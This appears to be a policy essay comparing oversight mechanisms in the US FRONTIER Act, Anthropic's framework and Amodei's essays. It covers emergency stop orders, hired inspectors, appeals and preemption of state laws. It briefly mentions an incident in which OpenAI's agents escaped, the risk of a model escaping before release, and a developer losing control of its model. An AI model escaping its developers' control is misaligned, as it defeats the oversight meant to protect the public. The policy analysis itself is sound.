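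A longer stop should therefore require more agreement. In the earlier example of three independent authorities, where 1 model in 100 is dangerous, a model that sets off one authority's alarm has only about a 14% chance of being dangerous. If a second authority agrees, the chance rises to 72%, and if all three agree, to 98%. But if one minister controls all three, three alarms are hardly more convincing than one. A sensible law might let any one authority pause a model for 14 days, require a second to agree to a stop of three months, and send anything longer to a court. The pause helps only if the authorities use it to gather new evidence, because repeating the same tests would mostly give the same answers.

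The burden of proof can shift in the same way. If a developer always has to prove that its model is safe, a hostile official can keep asking for one more test. If the government always has to prove danger first, a dangerous model may stay on sale for months while officials collect evidence. The law could let the government stop a model on reasonable suspicion for the first two weeks, then require it to provide stronger evidence the longer the stop lasts.

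Appeals against an order to stop a model have to finish while the model is still current. When the FAA revokes a pilot's licence in an emergency, the pilot has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there really is an emergency. The board must rule on that within five days and decide the whole case within 60. Developers could have a similar right, which would help when an authority wrongly stops a safe model. But nobody appeals when an authority fails to stop a dangerous one, so the law could also require an authority that receives a written alarm from another authority or a licensed inspector to stop the model within a few days or explain in writing why not.

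Authorities should publish their reasons on the day they act and put details that would help an attacker in a secret annex for judges and legislators. The FRONTIER Act's proposed emergency orders include several of these limits, but limits on formal orders don't cover informal requests. In June, OpenAI had no order to appeal because officials had only asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. Stricter rules for orders might encourage officials to make more informal requests, so the law should also require them to publish any request to delay or restrict a model.

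## Whom would the main US proposals still require the public to trust?

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal AI legislation as largely stalled. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in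 the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

The Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules, license the inspectors and receive incident reports. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, although most of the department's existing under secretaries need one. The president can dismiss the secretary at any time, and can have the secretary dismiss the Under Secretary, whom the bill does not protect from removal. The two officials are therefore much closer to one authority than two. The main checks on the Under Secretary's rules are that the public can comment on drafts and a court can strike down a final rule the official cannot justify.

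### Three tiers of developer

Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer. It would have to publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A frontier developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would then also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following the framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need an independent verification organization (IVO).

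The Act counts AI spending however a company records it in its accounts, so a company can't stay below the threshold by reclassifying it. But each of the upper tiers requires revenue as well as spending, so a start-up with billions from investors and no product would still have only the lightest duties.

The Under Secretary could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. This is odd because the Act tells the official to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take half as many after eight months. It would then fall outside the Act, and only Congress could bring it back. An Under Secretary could also release a friendly developer from IVO inspection by raising the spending threshold from $10 billion to $20 billion.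 The official would have to consult the public first and wait 180 days before the change took effect, which would give rivals and critics time to sue.

### An inspector the developer hires

The developer would choose and pay both the yearly auditor and the IVO. The Act bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. It also requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. These rules would not remove the inspector's wish to be hired again, which was the main problem in Gujarat and at the credit rating agencies.

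Some of the bill's other provisions would help. An IVO must see unredacted records and report at least every six months, noting any limits on its access. It must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to reproduce the findings, and could use this power for random re-checks like Gujarat's. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head the president cannot dismiss, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. The GAO is the best-protected checker in the bill, but it would study the market as a whole and could only make recommendations.

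The public would have to place more trust in the Under Secretary. The duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients. If the Under Secretary rejected every applicant as unsatisfactory, that duty would never begin. The GAO would presumably report that no IVOs had been licensed, but it could not license one itself.

The Act also gives IVOs broad immunity. If a model that an IVO approved caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. They could not demand the IVO's documents until a judge had considered a motion to dismiss. The immunity has a practical reason, since few small inspection firms could survive a claim for billions of dollars and insurers might refuse to cover them. But it also means courts would rarely examine an inspector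 who was merely careless. A cap on damages would have kept inspectors in business without removing that check.

### What counts as safe enough?

An IVO would judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths would cause 1,000 deaths on average. At $14 million a life, close to the figure US transport officials use, that is a loss of about $14 billion. If the developer expects $20 billion in benefits, the model could pass.

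Many people would reject that trade, particularly those who would bear the risk but get little of the benefit. Under the definition, a developer can also improve its position by forecasting larger benefits, without reducing the danger. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but Congress would still be letting an official and a private inspector decide how much risk the country should accept. Congress has the strongest claim to make that decision because it is elected.

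An IVO's bad verdict would also have less effect than it seems. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO then gives its opinion of that answer. A developer that fails to answer faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but one that answers with an inadequate plan does not clearly violate anything, because the Act itself does not order it to make the corrections. The Under Secretary might fill this gap by regulation. Until then, the developer would still judge its own model unless the danger was imminent.

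### Emergency orders

If the danger is imminent, the commerce secretary may suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and requires only a preliminary determination. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

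These limits would give developers much better protection than Anthropic had against the June directive. An order would have to describe the danger and, if possible, how to fix it. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The developer could demand a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the secretary would have to justify the order. It could also challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The main weakness is that courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A hostile secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for six weeks before any judge looked at the evidence.

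The Act would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any restriction imposed for that reason by other means. By October, the administration still had not published its framework for reviewing models. That month, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

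But whether the clause applies depends on the reason officials give. They could cite an ordinary security flaw in the model, or call its developer an unreliable supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The clause would also do little about a private request that a developer chose to follow. A judge might examine whether the official reason was the real one, but only if the developer was willing to sue a government whose approval it may need for its next model.

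### What the states would lose

The sponsors defend the bill as a single national standard, which Trahan's statement in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as something for developers "to build on". The bill would prevent states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits or incident reports, though they could still apply general laws, protect children, and regulate the businesses that use AI. It does not shield developers from ordinary lawsuits.

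State duties could lapse before federal ones replace them. The ban on state rules has no delayed starting date, but developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework, and IVO inspections would begin later still. The sponsors aimed the ban at the three existing state laws, though a court might decide that duties already in force are not "new". If the Under Secretary then licensed no IVOs, the country could have neither the federal inspections nor Illinois's yearly audits. Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal one takes effect.

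State attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules. But as in the June draft, a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's lawsuit. The state's case would resume only if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits, so a weak federal settlement could end the state's case permanently.

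The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so an IVO could examine a developer's ordinary business but might have to ignore the danger from the same model in a military operation. Congress and the courts could question whether the activity was lawful if they learned about it, but the bill doesn't provide for an inspector with the security clearance to find out.

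The Act also does not protect whistleblowers. An employee could report an incident confidentially, but the Act does not forbid the company to fire them for it. The Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer but only "may" review one from a member of the public. Employees are therefore least protected when the company has decided not to report an incident.

### An imminent danger in a favoured model

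Suppose the Act is in force, several federal departments use a developer's model, and the president has praised it as proof of America's lead. On 1 March, the developer's IVO finds that the model will give a novice unpublished instructions for making a dangerous virus, and concludes that the risk is imminent.

The IVO has to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, by 4 March. The secretary may issue an order that day but does not have to, and the Act sets no deadline for a reply, so the secretary could do nothing.

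By 8 March the IVO must also send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer replies a week later that it plans to improve its filters by the summer. The IVO, which has until 22 March to give its opinion, calls the plan inadequate. The Under Secretary receives the reply and the opinion by 29 March and could demand another assessment, but has no power to suspend the model and could be fired for protesting publicly.

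State attorneys general who opted in would receive the supplemental report. They could sue if the developer had missed a deadline or withheld records, but this developer has done neither. A state might instead ask a judge to restrict the model under a more general law, such as public nuisance law. That is probably the best remaining chance of stopping the model, although the developer would argue that federal law now covers the subject.

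Nobody else has a clear way to force the secretary to act. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), federal courts usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, and a challenge here would be even harder because the proposal says only that the secretary "may" act. The secretary has to tell Congress about an emergency order within three days, but does not have to report a referral that led to no order. If IVOs told the GAO that their warnings were going unanswered, its yearly report might mention it.

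Developers must publish a redacted version of each regular six-monthly report within 30 days, but they don't have to publish the supplemental ones. If the last regular report came out on 1 February, the next would be due by 1 August, and the public might not learn of the finding until the end of that month. Even then, the developer could black out the finding to protect public safety, and the Under Secretary would settle any dispute about the redaction. The IVO might be unable to speak out earlier, because the developer can bind it to confidentiality and the Act gives it no right to publish even the fact that it made a referral. After the referral, the developer could hire a different IVO.

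If the administration instead dislikes the developer, the secretary can act on the first day, and the developer gets a hearing, a deadline and eventually a judge. The Act therefore does much more to correct a wrongful stop than a wrongful failure to stop. Requiring the secretary to give every referral a signed, written answer within five days, with copies to Congress and the participating states, would remove much of the imbalance, although the secretary could still refuse to act.

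### Anthropic's framework and Amodei's essays

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for legislators published in June 2026, would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would bring in rich start-ups without a product, which escape the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act. The framework also suggests adding a capability threshold later if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

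Anthropic's framework is stronger than the Act on inspection. Each developer would need an outside evaluator within six months of the law's passage. Evaluators would publish their own reviews and could generally include anything except confidential details, even complaints about how the developer had treated them. To stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and highly rated ones "could be randomly assigned" in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay them. These measures are close to the package that worked in Gujarat, but Anthropic offers most of them as options. A legislature could adopt the framework's firm recommendations and still let each developer choose and pay its evaluator.

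The ratings would also require the public to trust whoever rates the evaluators. A rater could mark down an evaluator that had embarrassed a company the rater favored. Publishing the criteria and scores would help, since other evaluators could then compare the ratings with the published reviews.

Anthropic also wants governments to have some way to block dangerous models, and suggests several options. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrects a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency ask a court for these remedies. They could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk and require a specific violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

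That last safeguard would have prevented a minister from stopping a model on a hunch. It would also have prevented government scientists from acting on a danger they had found but the developer and its evaluator had both missed. As in the earlier voting example, requiring somebody else's agreement blocks fewer safe models but misses more dangerous ones. The court route seems the better protection, because a judge can consider evidence from anyone.

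Amodei's personal essays go further than his company's framework. In June he proposed a regulator modeled on agencies like the FAA, with the power to block or reverse an AI model's release. The FAA's reliance on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX is a warning about that approach. In September he called for slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

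His November essay lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) explains the less publicised ones. Developers would assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, rather than waiting for its release. Government agencies or testers they license would check the model, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Evaluators would work inside developers, as bank examiners do inside banks. To pace the frontier, a qualified agency would hold back models that reached a capability threshold without safeguards to match.

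Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, even without an imminent risk. It would catch dangers that the FRONTIER Act leaves to the developer, such as a model that might escape or be stolen before release. But it would also give one agency great power over companies whose models no outsider has seen. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. He has not yet said who would appoint the agency's head or who could overrule the agency, and these questions matter as much as the principles.

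| Function | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Congress and the Under Secretary set minimum requirements; developers write their own frameworks | Legislators and an agency set requirements; developers write their own frameworks | Legislators, with capability thresholds that an agency runs |
| Measuring compliance | The developer, plus an auditor and an IVO it hires | The developer, plus an evaluator that an agency might assign | Agencies or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |
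| Judging the result | IVO gives an opinion; the commerce secretary decides whether danger is imminent | Evaluator gives an opinion; the agency looks for listed violations | A qualified agency |
| Stopping a model | The commerce secretary alone | The agency, or a court at its request | Government, including during training |
| Reviewing decisions | A hearing at Commerce, then federal court | Expedited court review | A defined administrative process, not yet described |

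Anthropic and Amodei would leave the states with more power than the Act does. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the framework. Amodei wrote in November that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage with approval. Amodei also wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Both positions preserve a second authority that the president cannot dismiss.

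OpenAI published its own essay on the same day as Amodei's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which would rise only as developers proved their safeguards. According to Parekh, the essay includes no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement. Nobody outside the companies could block a model under such a plan. The public would have to trust competing developers to agree on a limit, measure their own models against it and stop when they reached it. The record of voluntary promises suggests that competition would soon strain such an agreement.

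### Are the companies writing rules for themselves?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the White House adviser, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In September, Sacks had told CBS that safety was up to the developers and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic's work on regulation had often been accused of being regulatory capture.

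Stigler's theory partly supports the charge. Requiring a licence to train could benefit a company that already has a powerful model, because a rival trying to catch up would need an agency's permission. Anthropic's staff also know the testing methods that a regulator would probably adopt. But the leading developers usually reach a new capability before others, so a capability threshold would tend to stop them first. The risk of capture would be greatest if a law covered new training runs but exempted existing models. Legislators can avoid this exemption by applying the same test to both.

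Sacks's alternative would avoid regulatory capture by having almost no regulator, but the developer would then write the rule, measure compliance, judge the result and decide whether to stop. That would not resolve a concern that Anthropic has too much influence over its own supervision, because Anthropic would be supervising itself.

Critics on the left share the suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that designs its own rules can leave out whatever would hurt it most, and readers may not notice. Amodei partly agrees. Stanton reports that he warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

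Readers can check a company's proposal clause by clause for signs of self-interest. Several parts of Anthropic's framework run against its commercial interests, including fines that rise with global revenue, evaluators it might not choose, and continued exposure to lawsuits. Other parts are more lenient than existing law. The framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours. Its strictest ideas also tend to be optional. Legislators can use the expertise in such a document without accepting its choices, provided they have their own technical staff to identify what is missing.

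Other critics say the bill asks too little. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did not do enough about the dangers of advanced AI. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the July bill, said that the escape of OpenAI's agents was exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, however, a report of such an incident would be confidential. States that opt in would see it, but Congress would get only anonymous, aggregated figures once a year, starting in 2028, so the public might never learn which company had lost control of its model.

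Developers have a reasonable objection to sharing so much, because every auditor, agency and state office that holds their records gives spies another target. The bill addresses this objection by letting developers impose security rules on inspectors and redact what they publish. Keeping the most sensitive files on the developer's premises would reduce the risk further, and the bill already allows this for the yearly audit. A developer in the top tier would also face two overlapping inspections, although the auditor checks whether it followed its framework and the IVO checks whether the framework is any good.

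The cost is a weaker objection. If an IVO charged $20 million a year, a developer that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would have paid $60 million in that time, or at most 0.6% of its AI spending. Delay would probably cost more than the fee, but the Act does not require a developer to get an IVO's approval before releasing a model.

Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" and said that the country needed one that could pass this Congress and win the president's signature. That is a fair defence of a compromise, but preemption makes a weak compromise more harmful. States can add what a modest federal floor lacks, but if the federal law also displaces theirs, the public will depend on the commerce secretary to use a discretionary power.
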